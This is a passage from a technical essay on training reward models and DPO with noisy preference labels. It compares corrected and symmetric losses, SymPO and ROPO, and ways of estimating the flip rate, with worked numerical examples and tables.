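where R_max is the largest reward, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and C_π is the average of π/π_ref under the one policy used for comparison. For infinite classes, a measure of the class's size replaces |Π|. The bound goes to zero as n grows, needs coverage of only one policy, and does not require the policies to be log-linear. It also shows that the corrected loss is not necessary for the 1/√n rate. Chowdhury and others had obtained a worse rate for the likelihood in 2023, which led them to design the corrected loss.

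The theorem still assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that training finds the best policy in the class, which gradient descent on a neural network does not guarantee. The exponential factor is also large, about 55 for R_max = 2, and the amount of data required grows with its square.

### The classical bound on classification error

Natarajan and colleagues' 2013 theorem bounds how much the clean loss of a classifier trained on the corrected loss exceeds that of the best classifier in the class. The main term is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) times a measure of the class's complexity, which typically shrinks as 1/√n. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) appears because the correction can make the loss steeper by that factor. If the loss is classification-calibrated, a small excess loss also means a small excess classification error, provided that the class is rich enough.

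The classical bound needs no curvature constant, coverage condition or Bradley–Terry model, and it holds even if no classifier in the class is correct. But it covers errors only on pairs like those in the dataset, so it barely constrains the reward of a policy that writes different responses. Suppose the reference policy gives one response a probability of 1%, and that response is barely worse than the rest. It appears in about 2% of pairs, so a model that scores it one point too high but makes no other mistake misorders at most 2% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, the same mistake multiplies the response's odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, and the trained policy would choose it more than 99% of the time.

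## Symmetric losses, which work without the flip rate

The corrected loss needs the flip rate, and a wrong value leaves an error that more data does not remove. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every margin z. Training on such a loss does not require the flip rate, because flips change the average loss of every model in the same way.

### Why the flip rate drops out

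Let z be the margin under the clean label. A flip reverses its sign, so the average loss over flips is (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z). For a symmetric loss, ℓ(−z) is K − ℓ(z), which gives

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

Averaged over all comparisons, the risk on flipped labels is (1 − 2ε) times the clean risk, plus εK. Since ε is below 1/2 and εK is the same for every model, a model with a lower clean risk than another also has a lower risk on flipped labels. Both risks therefore have the same minimizer, whether the models are linear or neural, and whatever the clean win probabilities are.

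The corrected loss leads to the same conclusion. For a symmetric loss, it equals (ℓ(z) − εK)/(1 − 2ε), which is the original loss shifted and rescaled, so it has the same minimizers.

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, credit the symmetry condition to Manwani and Sastry (2013), while Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, cite Ghosh and colleagues' 2015 proof that the condition is sufficient for robustness to label noise. Van Rooyen and colleagues add a converse, that the loss must be symmetric if the noisy and clean risks are to rank all scorers, including those that choose their scores at random, in the same order on every dataset. If flips need only leave the minimizer's accuracy unchanged, the squared loss with linear scorers also qualifies.

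### The sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses

The table gives the three common symmetric losses and three that fail the condition. The last three columns show ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z).

| Loss | ℓ(z) | Sum at z = 0 | Sum at z = 1 | Sum at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(z)) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, 1/2 − z/2)) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−z)) | 1.39 | 1.63 | 4.04 |
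| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Squared | (1 − z)² | 2 | 4 | 34 |

For any loss, the risk on flipped labels is (1 − 2ε) times the clean risk plus ε times the average of ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z). When this sum varies with z, the second term favors some models over others. For the logistic loss, the sum grows roughly like the size of the margin, so the second term favors less confident models. For the hinge loss, the sum is constant between −1 and 1 and grows outside that range. For the squared loss, it is 2 + 2z².

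The unhinged loss is the hinge loss without the cutoff at zero, and it is the only convex symmetric loss, apart from rescaling and shifting. If ℓ(z) is convex, then so is ℓ(−z), which equals K − ℓ(z) for a symmetric loss. This means ℓ and −ℓ are both convex, so ℓ must be a straight line. Any non-constant symmetric loss that never goes below zero is therefore non-convex. The sigmoid and ramp losses are examples, and training on them can get stuck in a poor local minimum even with a linear scorer.

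Long and Servedio's counterexample does not apply to the unhinged loss, because that loss falls without limit instead of tending to zero. Van Rooyen and colleagues tested the unhinged loss on 800 examples from a version of the counterexample with 40% flips. It made no errors in any of 125 trials, while the hinge loss had an average error of 42%. With linear scorers and a penalty on the squared length of the weights, the unhinged loss's minimizer again points along m, the average winner-minus-loser vector.

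Strong regularization provably makes other convex losses behave the same way. A heavy penalty keeps every margin near zero, where a smooth loss is nearly linear. For the hinge loss, the match is exact once the penalty is large enough to keep all margins between −1 and 1. Short DPO runs also keep margins small. The logistic loss's values at margins of 0.5 and −0.5 sum to 1.45, only slightly above the sum of 1.39 at zero.

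Symmetric losses also help with errors in pairs built without annotators. Suppose a developer records a strong model's response as the winner over a weak model's. Every response is either good or bad, 80% of the strong model's responses and 30% of the weak model's are good, and good responses look alike whichever model wrote them, as do bad ones. Then 56% of the pairs are the right way round, 6% are reversed, and 38% contain two good or two bad responses. By a theorem of Charoenphakdee and colleagues, the average symmetric loss on these pairs is 0.5 times the average on good-versus-bad pairs, plus K/4, so both averages have the same minimizer, and the developer doesn't need to know the 80% or the 30%. The assumption that the two models' good responses look alike is strong, though, since models have recognizable styles.

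### SymPO's argument for a better policy

SymPO, the method of Nishimori and colleagues, applies a symmetric loss to DPO's margin z. If annotators see the responses in random order, the separate flip rates for the two positions average to a single rate, and the theorem applies. With the sigmoid loss, a pair's loss is σ(−z), the Bradley–Terry probability that the recorded loser would win. The ramp loss falls to zero at a margin of 1 in their formula but at 1/2 in their printed code.

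Their theory goes from the loss to the policy in three steps. The opening step is classification calibration. On a pair whose first response wins with probability p and leads by a score of s, the average of a symmetric loss is

(2p − 1)ℓ(s) + (1 − p)K.

When p is above 1/2, the best s is wherever ℓ is lowest, and when p is below 1/2 it is the same point with the sign reversed. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that a symmetric loss is calibrated exactly when it gets lower on positive margins than it does anywhere else. The sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses all qualify. (A constant loss is symmetric and useless.)

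Symmetric losses also bound the share of comparisons that a model orders wrongly. For the sigmoid loss, this share exceeds the lowest possible share by at most twice the model's excess risk on clean labels. Flips multiply excess risk by 1 − 2ε, so the bound is 2/(1 − 2ε) times the excess risk on flipped labels, or 3.3 times at ε = 0.2.

Nishimori and colleagues then go from the sign of each score to the ranking of all responses. They assume that the response with the higher true reward wins more than half of its clean comparisons, and that every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data. They conclude that the reward minimizing any calibrated loss ranks the responses correctly.

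The final step shows that a correct order is enough for improvement. Let w(a) = π(a)/π_ref(a) be the factor by which training changes a response's probability. The average of w under the reference policy is 1, so the gain in average true reward is

(average of r·w) − (average of r)(average of w),

with all averages taken under π_ref. This is the covariance between the true reward and w. If the implicit rewards are in the right order, w rises with the true reward, and the covariance is positive unless all rewards are equal. The same conclusion holds for RLHF, because the optimal policy reweights the reference policy by exp(r/β), which also rises with r.

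### Wins minus losses

The ranking step has a gap because its proof relies on a theorem about scores that can take any value on each pair, but reward models score a pair by the difference between its two rewards. The earlier three-response example meets both assumptions, yet the calibrated hinge loss gives b and c equal rewards although b usually wins. The claim therefore does not hold for every calibrated loss.

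It does hold for the two losses that SymPO uses, because neither forces a compromise between pairs. If a reward ranks the responses correctly, scaling it up increases every margin in the direction of the more frequent winner, so the average sigmoid loss approaches its lowest possible value on all pairs simultaneously. The ramp loss reaches its minimum when the rewards of neighboring responses are at least 1 apart.

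The unhinged loss does. Give each response its own free score, as if no two responses had anything in common. The total loss over n comparisons is then

n − (sum over responses of (wins − losses) × score).

Without a limit on the scores, this loss has no minimum. With a penalty on the squared scores, the best score for each response is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Flips shrink this difference by a factor of 1 − 2ε on average, so the order of the expected differences doesn't change. This is the simplest case of the robustness theorem.

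But a response's count depends on which responses it was compared with and how often. Suppose annotators compare a with b 10 times and a wins 7, a with c 10 times and a wins 8, and b with c 100 times and b wins 70. The counts are 10 for a, 36 for b and −46 for c. The unhinged loss ranks b above a, although a usually beats b, and more data in the same proportions would not change this. If all pairs are equally common, the counts follow the true order under the Bradley–Terry model. When both responses are samples from one policy, a response's count also scales with its own probability, so a common response that is slightly better than average can outrank a rare one that is much better.

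Limiting the scores to between −B and B is worse than using a penalty. The best score is then B for every response with more wins than losses and −B for every response with fewer, so a and b tie. Nishimori and colleagues' theory covers the unhinged loss, but they train language models with only the sigmoid and ramp losses.

### What happens to the reward sizes

Under a symmetric loss, as under the hinge loss, a response that wins 51% of the time has the same best score as one that wins 99% of the time, because the best score depends on the win probability p only through the sign of 2p − 1.

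For the sigmoid loss, that best score is infinite. Liang and colleagues state in their Theorem 3.4 that minimizing this loss gives a preference probability of 1 to the response that wins more than half of clean comparisons and 0 to the other, whatever the flip rate. They assume that the model's parameters lie in a closed and bounded set. Margins would normally stay finite in such a set, so the result is better read as a limit that training approaches. Nishimori and colleagues allow for this by stating their ranking result for sequences of rewards as well as for exact minimizers.

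In that limit, all the probability for a prompt goes to the single top-ranked response. This satisfies SymPO's guarantee, because always giving the best response earns at least as much reward as the reference policy. But it can do poorly on DPO's objective, J, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose two responses have rewards of 0 and 0.1, the reference policy gives the better one a probability of 1%, and β = 0.1. The policy that maximizes J raises that probability to 2.7%. A policy that always gives the better response raises the average reward by 0.099, but its KL divergence is 4.6, so its J is −0.36, compared with 0.001 for the reference policy.

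In RLHF, the reward model's scores feed into exp(r/β), and their scale depends on how long the reward model trained. So β alone doesn't determine the trade-off between reward and staying near the reference policy, and it must be retuned for each reward model.

Real training stops well before the limit, and this preserves some information about size. Take one pair with a free score s and follow gradient descent in very small steps from s = 0. The push on s is (2q − 1)σ(s)σ(−s), where q is the observed win probability. If t is the number of steps times the step size, the score satisfies

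s + sinh(s) = (2q − 1)t/2.

With clean labels, the scores are:

| Clean win probability | Sigmoid loss, t = 8 | Sigmoid loss, t = 800 | Minimum of the logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 2.42 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 1.58 | 6.65 | 4.60 |

After a short run, the near-even pair has barely moved, and the two scores differ by a factor of about 40. After a run 100 times as long, they differ by a factor of less than 3. The number of steps therefore partly determines the sizes of the scores, which the minimum determines for the logistic loss. Flips slow training. For any model, the gradient of the noisy risk is 1 − 2ε times the clean gradient, so with unlimited data, training at ε = 0.2 follows the same path as training on clean labels with a step size 0.6 times as large.

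β also plays a different role under a symmetric loss. Under the logistic loss, β determines the optimum, where the log-ratio of probabilities is the reward gap divided by β. Under a symmetric loss, it determines only how far the policy moves before the gradient fades. The ramp loss goes flat at a margin of 1, which at β = 0.1 is reached when training has multiplied the odds between two responses by exp(10), or about 22,000. If no other pair constrains the score, the ramp loss pushes a pair to that point even when the winner wins only 51% of the time, whereas DPO's optimum for the same pair multiplies the odds by 1.5.

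Charoenphakdee and colleagues designed a convex alternative, the barrier hinge loss. It equals r − z for margins z between −r and r, which makes it symmetric in that range, and it rises steeply outside the range to discourage margins there. Applied to DPO's margin, it would keep implicit reward gaps near or below r and so limit how far the policy can drift. It would still give the same gap to a pair whose winner is preferred 51% of the time and a pair whose winner is preferred 99% of the time.

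### Responses that nobody compared

The sizes of the gaps also help rank pairs that annotators never compared. In the earlier example, annotators compare only a with b, b with c, and a with d. On clean labels, the logistic loss recovers gaps of 2, 2 and 4.5, which put d above c. The sigmoid loss can determine only that b and d beat a and that c beats b. Its lowest possible value is the same whether d is above or below c.

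This is why SymPO's theorem assumes that every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data. Preference datasets usually have only two of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt. How the model ranks the others depends on how it generalizes from other prompts, which the theorem does not cover.

The guarantee also requires unlimited data and a reward class flexible enough to contain the right order. With a restricted class, flips still do not move the minimizer, but it may misorder some pairs even on clean labels. Nishimori and colleagues say their guarantee does not fully extend to finite samples. A flexible model can still memorize the flipped labels and bring the average sigmoid training loss close to zero.

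### Small gradients on contradicted pairs

Differentiating the symmetry condition ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K gives ℓ′(z) = ℓ′(−z), so the slope is the same at opposite margins. On any given pair, a flipped label therefore produces a gradient of the same size as the correct label would, but in the opposite direction. The average gradient is 1 − 2ε times the clean gradient at every margin and never points against the clean label, whereas the average gradient of the logistic loss points against it once the margin exceeds the ceiling of log((1 − ε)/ε).

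The same equation sets the price. A loss whose gradient fades on pairs that the model already gets right must fade equally on pairs that it gets badly wrong. The table gives the size of each gradient weight relative to its value at a margin of zero:

| Observed margin z | Logistic | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.42 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
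| 2 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0 | 1 |

When a well-trained model contradicts a label at a margin of −4, the label is probably flipped, and the sigmoid loss limits the damage by giving the pair a small weight. If the label is correct, that small weight slows the model's correction. Suppose a correctly labeled pair's margin can change independently of other pairs, and both losses use the same step size. Moving the margin from −4 to 0 then takes about 13 times as long with the sigmoid loss as with the logistic loss, and moving it from −8 to 0 takes about 330 times as long. Under the ramp loss, a pair with a margin below −1 has zero gradient, so its margin can recover only if training on other pairs changes the model.

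DPO usually avoids the worst of this because every margin starts at zero, where the sigmoid loss is steepest. The risk is greater for a reward model initialized from an earlier one, or for a pattern that is rare in the data. If longer answers win in most training pairs, the model may confidently prefer them even on the few prompts where shorter answers are better. The correct labels on those prompts then look like flipped labels, and the loss gives them little weight.

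Small gradients also slow the memorization of flipped labels without preventing it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained convolutional networks on heavily corrupted labels to tell airplanes from horses. With the sigmoid loss, the network's ranking score fell as training continued, though more slowly than with losses that don't benefit from symmetry. The unhinged loss, whose gradient never shrinks, did poorly in their convolutional networks, and they suggest this may be because it has no lower bound.

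### ROPO's mixture of logistic and sigmoid terms

Liang and colleagues keep part of the logistic loss. The loss in their method, ROPO, is

4α/(1 + α)² · log(1 + exp(−z)) + 4α²/(1 + α)² · σ(−z),

so the sigmoid term has α times the weight of the logistic term. They use α = 14 in their main experiments, which makes the two weights 3.48 and 0.25. The common factor sets the largest gradient weight to 1. At a margin of −4 the weight is 0.31, so a strongly contradicted pair still gets some correction, and however negative the margin becomes, the weight stays above 0.25.

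They give two reasons for the logistic term. It leads to a "softer" optimal preference probability, which they think could keep a model from discriminating against minorities. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, the sigmoid loss alone pushes the model towards always giving the majority's answer. The logistic term also puts larger weights on contradicted pairs, which they think may be useful when the labels are clean.

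The logistic term makes the best gap finite, but the gap is still far larger than the log-odds. For a pair with a free score, let u = σ(s) be the fitted win probability. Setting the average gradient to zero gives

u − q = α(2q − 1)u(1 − u).

Without the right-hand side, the solution would be u = q, the logistic loss's answer. The table gives the resulting gaps for α = 14:

| Clean win probability | Logistic, clean labels | Logistic, 20% flips | ROPO, clean labels | ROPO, 20% flips |
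|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 3.81 | 2.83 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 7.29 | 3.76 |

The gap rises with the win probability, so the mixture keeps information that the sigmoid loss discards, but it is no longer exactly robust to flips. With 20% flips, the gap for the response that wins 99% of the time falls by nearly half, compared with 71% under the logistic loss. The mixture also exaggerates close preferences. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.32 multiplies the odds in favor of a response that wins 51% of the time by about 23. A smaller α would bring the gaps closer to the log-odds but make them more sensitive to flips.

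ROPO also uses the loss to find suspect labels, and between rounds of training it drops the pairs with the highest losses. Liang and colleagues support this by comparing the loss's two terms, logistic and sigmoid. They show that if 30% of labels are flipped and the better response wins 60% of clean comparisons, the logistic loss is sure to be higher on a flipped label than on a correct one only if the model's preference probabilities are within 4 percentage points of that loss's optimum. For the sigmoid loss, they only need to be within 50 points.

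The two conditions have a similar effect despite their different numbers. The logistic loss's optimum for such a pair is 54%, so the model stays above 50% if it is within 4 points of the optimum. The sigmoid loss's optimum is 100%, so the model stays above 50% if it is within 50 points. Both conditions guarantee that the model orders the two pairs correctly, and any decreasing loss is then higher on the flipped label. The sigmoid loss leaves more room for error because it keeps pushing the probability away from 50%, while the logistic loss settles at 54%. The paper counts a label as clean if it names the response that wins more than half the time, so a sincere minority choice looks like a flip, and the filter tends to remove it.

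## Estimating the flip rate from preference data

The corrected loss needs the flip rate ε, which preference datasets don't record. Comparisons alone can't determine it, because the observed win probability q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p depends on two unknowns, ε and p. Every method of estimating ε therefore assumes that some pairs have a winner that is certain, assumes that rewards follow a particular curve, or uses a sample of rechecked labels.

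### Pairs with a certain winner

A response's clean win probability p cannot be negative, so its observed win probability cannot fall below the flip rate ε. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, proved this bound for class-conditional noise and showed that it is exact at an input whose clean label is certain, called an anchor point. They estimate each class's flip rate as the lowest probability that a fitted model gives to the other label on any training example. For pairs with symmetric noise, observed win probabilities range from ε to 1 − ε.

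Mixture proportion estimation, which Clayton Scott and others developed for noisy labels, gives the same answer by a different method. When the responses are in random order, a share 1 − ε of the pairs recorded as wins for slot one are true slot-one wins, and a share ε are true slot-two wins. The shares are reversed for pairs recorded as wins for slot two. The method subtracts as much of the distribution of recorded slot-two wins from that of recorded slot-one wins as possible without making any density negative. If some pair is a certain win for slot two, the largest multiple that can be subtracted is ε/(1 − ε), or 0.25 at ε = 0.2. Liu and Tao point out that their method needs the same condition as Scott's.

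For preference data, an anchor point is a pair so unequal that nobody would sincerely choose the worse response. Liu and Tao think anchor points are easy to find in ordinary classification, where an example far from the boundary will do. They are rarer when both responses come from the same policy. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the worse response in the most lopsided pair has a clean win probability of 0.05. The lowest observed probability, which serves as the estimate of ε, is then 0.14. With no flips, it would be 0.05. The estimate is too high unless the dataset contains an anchor point.

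Sampling error biases the flip rate downward when it is estimated from the lowest estimated probability. Suppose 10,000 pairs all have certain winners, the flip rate is 0.15, and the estimated probabilities have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of the 10,000 estimates will be about 0.03, because taking a minimum selects the largest downward error. Averaging over pairs known to be lopsided would give a much steadier estimate.

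The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Liu and Tao found that a logistic model of the observed labels worked poorly, and they used density ratio estimation instead. When labels from a Bradley–Terry model are flipped at rate ε, the observed probabilities level off at ε and 1 − ε. A logistic curve approaches 0 and 1, so it misses the plateaus that reveal the flip rate. A neural reward model can do worse by memorizing the flipped labels and giving them probabilities near 1.

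Developers could create anchors by pairing a sensible answer with an answer to a different question and counting how often annotators choose the mismatched one. This measures the flip rate on easy pairs. If annotators err more on hard pairs, it underestimates the flip rate for the rest of the dataset.

### Many flip rates can fit the same data

Suppose unlimited data showed that observed win probabilities range from 0.3 to 0.7. With ε = 0, those are also the clean probabilities, and the largest reward gap is 0.85. With ε = 0.2, the clean probabilities range from 0.17 to 0.83, and the largest gap is 1.61. With ε = 0.3, the clean probabilities range from 0 to 1, and the gap is unbounded. All three flip rates give the same observed probability for every pair, so the data rule out only flip rates above 0.3.

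Song, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Convex and Non-Convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels*, explain that the flip rates are identifiable, meaning that only one value of each fits the data, under a logistic model for the clean labels but not without such a model. They warn that slight departures from the assumed model can lead to very different estimates, so they treat the rates as known.

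The problem is worse when the flip rate can vary with the input. Song and colleagues give an example in which the observed data are identical whether a third of the true 1s or a third of the true 0s are flipped at one input. If the observed labels there split evenly, the clean probability of a 1 is 3/4 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, so the data don't even determine which true label is more common.

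### What three responses reveal under the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model helps identify the flip rate ε because its log-odds are reward gaps, which add up across pairs. In the earlier example with rewards 0, 2 and 4, a 10% flip rate produced observed log-odds that did not add up. One can therefore look for the value of ε that makes the log-odds add up again after correcting for flips.

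There is a formula for it. For each pair, let m = 2q − 1, the observed lead of the better response. Flips multiply the clean lead 2p − 1 by 1 − 2ε, and under the Bradley–Terry model the clean lead is tanh(s/2), where s is the reward gap. Let m₁ and m₂ be the observed leads across two adjacent gaps and m₃ the lead across the outer gap. The addition rule for tanh then gives

(1 − 2ε)² = m₁m₂m₃ / (m₁ + m₂ − m₃).

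In the example, the leads are 0.609, 0.609 and 0.771. The right-hand side is 0.64, so 1 − 2ε is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, the only solution below 1/2. The formula fails if two of the responses have equal rewards, because the numerator and denominator are then both zero.

The precision of the estimate of ε depends on the gaps. With gaps of 2 and 2, an error of one percentage point in the outer probability moves the estimate by about 1.5 points. With gaps of 0.5 and 0.5 and a true rate of 0.1, an outer probability that is one point too low gives an estimate of 0.22, and one that is a point too high gives a value of 1 − 2ε above 1, which is impossible for any flip rate. Estimating that outer probability with a standard error of one point takes more than 2,000 labels on that pair alone. Small gaps provide little information about ε because tanh is nearly linear near zero, and flips only change its slope.

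The estimate also depends on the Bradley–Terry curve being right. If annotators never err but 10% of them have the opposite taste, with rewards 0, −2 and −4, the observed win probabilities are exactly those of 10% flips, and the formula returns 0.1. The formula also fails if clean preferences follow the probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the Gaussian cumulative distribution. With adjacent gaps of one standard deviation, it estimates a true flip rate of 0.1 as 0.084, and with no flips it gives a value of 1 − 2ε above 1, which implies a negative flip rate.

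### Fitting the rate along with the rewards

Most datasets have one label per pair, so developers would have to pool evidence across pairs through a reward model. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) first fits the rewards and the flip rate ε together on the training comparisons, using the forward-corrected likelihood. It then discards that estimate of ε, freezes the rewards, and re-estimates their scale and ε on held-out comparisons. Estimating ε on the training data understates it, presumably because a reward model that has partly fitted the flipped labels makes them look correct.

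Estimates from held-out data can have the opposite bias, because a reward model's own mistakes look like flips. Suppose every clean label is certain, 10% of labels are flipped, and the model confidently misorders 5% of held-out pairs. The model agrees with 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the labels, so the estimated flip rate is 14%.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) drops the single rate and gives each pair its own flip probability, from a logistic regression on features that include response length and the implicit reward margin. It alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model. The method can capture annotators who err more on long responses, but its estimates rest on the assumed form of the regression. The example from Song and colleagues shows how little the observed labels constrain rates that vary freely. (A later section covers the contamination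 estimate in Hölder-DPO, a variant designed for outliers.)

Software that flags suspect labels doesn't avoid the problem. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran a tool called Cleanlab on five public datasets and reported the share of flagged samples as an estimated noise ratio:

| Dataset | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
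| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.77% |

A developer should not put these numbers into the corrected loss. If the figure for SHP were its flip rate, its labels would be barely better than coin tosses. The sample count for HH-RLHF is twice the number of pairs in its training set, which suggests each response was a separate sample labeled "chosen" or "rejected". If so, a flag may only mean that a good response lost to a better one.

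### Agreement between annotators

Repeated labels seem to offer a direct measurement. If two annotators label the same pair independently, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 1/2 + 2(q − 1/2)². Averaged over pairs, the agreement rate is

A = 1/2 + 2(1 − 2ε)² × (average of (p − 1/2)²).

If every clean label is certain, the average is 1/4, and solving for ε gives

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2.

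For the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, this is 0.245.

But the formula for A contains only the product of two unknowns, the flip factor and how lopsided the clean preferences are. If every pair is equally lopsided, the flip rate that produces 63% agreement falls quickly as clean preferences become less certain:

| Clean win probability of the better response | Flip rate implied by 63% agreement |
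|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.245 |
| 0.90 | 0.181 |
| 0.80 | 0.075 |
| 0.755 | 0 |

The agreement formula therefore gives an upper bound on ε, provided that both annotators have the same flip rate and err independently. A later section covers rates that differ between annotators. Collecting more labels per pair would estimate q more precisely but still leave p and ε undetermined.

Asking the same person about a pair twice is more informative than comparing different people's answers. If each annotator's taste is fixed and they have forgotten their first answer, they agree with themselves with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², where ε is the flip rate, even on pairs where different people disagree. This would measure slips of attention but miss errors that the person repeats, such as misreading the same proof in the same way.

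### A small set of clean labels

Song and colleagues mention that a validation set with both true and noisy labels can be used to estimate the flip rate. The simplest version is to take a random sample of comparisons, establish the clean label for each, and count the mismatches. With 500 pairs and a flip rate of 0.2, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, which is precise enough for most uses.

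Clean labels are hard to define because an expert who relabels a pair reports their own preference, which may differ from the first annotator's sincere preference. If the preference probability p is 0.8 on every pair and neither annotator ever makes a mistake, they still disagree 32% of the time. To measure flips, an audit has to use pairs with a definite answer or ask the original annotators whether the recorded labels match what they meant.

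*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses clean labels to train a small network that predicts flip rates for each example. The data are binary labels on single responses, such as a like or a dislike. For each response, the network predicts μ, the rate at which a clean 1 is recorded as 0, and ν, the rate at which a clean 0 is recorded as 1. The method converts each observed label r into a corrected label, (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν), and adjusts the network until the corrected labels resemble the clean ones.

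The method measures resemblance by optimal transport, which finds the way of moving one collection of points onto another with the smallest total distance. The distance between a noisy example and a clean one is larger if their labels differ or if their responses have distant embeddings. A corrected label therefore has to resemble the clean labels of similar responses. The method then trains a reward model on Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss, using each response's own estimated rates, μ and ν.

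Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is unbiased if the flip rates are right, which follows from the classical argument. Their theorem that the method finds the right rates needs much stronger assumptions, including that both clean labels occur among the near neighbors of every response, which is the reverse of having anchor points. A deeper problem is that the distributions of corrected and clean labels can match exactly only if the estimated rates are zero. With both estimated rates at 0.2, for example, the corrected labels are 1.33 and −0.33, while clean labels are 1 and 0. Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the averages match separately for responses with a clean 1 and those with a clean 0, which comes close to assuming the result. Without that assumption, matching the overall average at each response gives one equation for two unknown rates.

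The experiments are more encouraging. Pan and colleagues converted the scores in three datasets to binary labels, kept 5% of the labels clean, and flipped some of the rest with probabilities that depended on another reward model's prediction. The table gives the trained reward models' R² on clean test data. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative R² means predictions worse than always guessing the average.

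| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one global rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Forward correction, a rate per response | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |
| Best rival method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |

Using a single flip rate achieved between a quarter and a half of CleanRM's gain over the ordinary loss. The noise varied between responses by design, so the comparison favors methods that use a separate rate for each response. CleanRM also had the lowest mean squared error on all three datasets, but several other methods had a lower mean absolute error. On HelpSteer, CleanRM's mean absolute error was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for the best method.

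Qwen3-8B was also safer when trained against CleanRM's rewards. On HarmBench, a set of jailbreak prompts, 79.4% of its responses were safe, compared with 66.5% when it was trained against a reward model that used the ordinary loss. All the flips were simulated, so the results do not show how well the method finds real annotators' errors. Pan and colleagues leave paired comparisons to future work.

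### Tuning the rate on noisy validation labels

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation. This can work without clean labels because, under symmetric noise, held-out accuracy on noisy labels ranks models in the same order as clean accuracy, whatever the true ε is.

Label flips make it harder to detect a difference in accuracy between two models. At a flip rate ε of 0.3, models with clean accuracies of 70% and 72% score 58% and 58.8% on the noisy labels. If the two models disagree on 10% of pairs, the gap reaches two standard errors with about 1,000 clean validation pairs or 6,250 noisy ones.

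Accuracy also depends only on the order of responses. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, the directions of the parameters were equally accurate under the ordinary and corrected losses, so validation accuracy could hardly have distinguished ε = 0 from the correct flip rate. The reward gaps did differ in size, which matters in DPO because β converts those gaps into odds.

The held-out corrected loss cannot be used to choose ε because each candidate rate defines a different loss. Suppose a model has a clean margin of 2 on every pair and the true flip rate is 0.2. Its average corrected loss on noisy labels is 0.38 at an assumed rate of 0.1, 0.13 at 0.2 and −0.37 at 0.3. For any model with a positive average observed margin, a higher assumed rate always gives a lower loss. The forward-corrected likelihood is comparable across rates because it is the probability of the observed labels. Choosing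 ε by that likelihood relies on the Bradley–Terry curve, as the formula for three responses does.

### The cost of a wrong rate

Let ε be the true rate and ε′ the rate in the corrected loss. For a pair with clean margin z, flips add εz to the average logistic loss. The correction subtracts ε′/(1 − 2ε′) times the observed margin, which averages (1 − 2ε)z. The average corrected loss is therefore

ℓ(z) + ((ε − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′)) z.

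If ε′ is too low, the leftover term penalizes wide margins. With ε = 0.2 and ε′ = 0.1, the term is 0.125z, the same penalty that a flip rate of 12.5%, instead of 20%, would add to the ordinary loss. If ε′ is too high, the term is negative and rewards wide margins without limit.

The two errors have very different consequences. The table gives the reward gap that minimizes the average corrected loss on a single pair when the true rate is 0.1:

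| Assumed rate ε′ | p = 0.60 | p = 0.80 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 1.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.19 | 2.20 |
| 0.10 (correct) | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.94 |
| 0.15 | 0.47 | 1.68 | no finite optimum |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 2.20 | no finite optimum |

For p = 0.95 and ε′ = 0.2, the fitted win probability would have to be 1.1, which is impossible, so the average loss has no minimum and keeps falling by about 0.1 for every extra point of reward gap. Even when a minimum exists, DPO magnifies the error in the assumed flip rate. At β = 0.1 and p = 0.8, assuming a flip rate of 0.2 instead of 0.1 multiplies the trained policy's odds between the two responses by about 3,300, while assuming no flips divides them by about 30.

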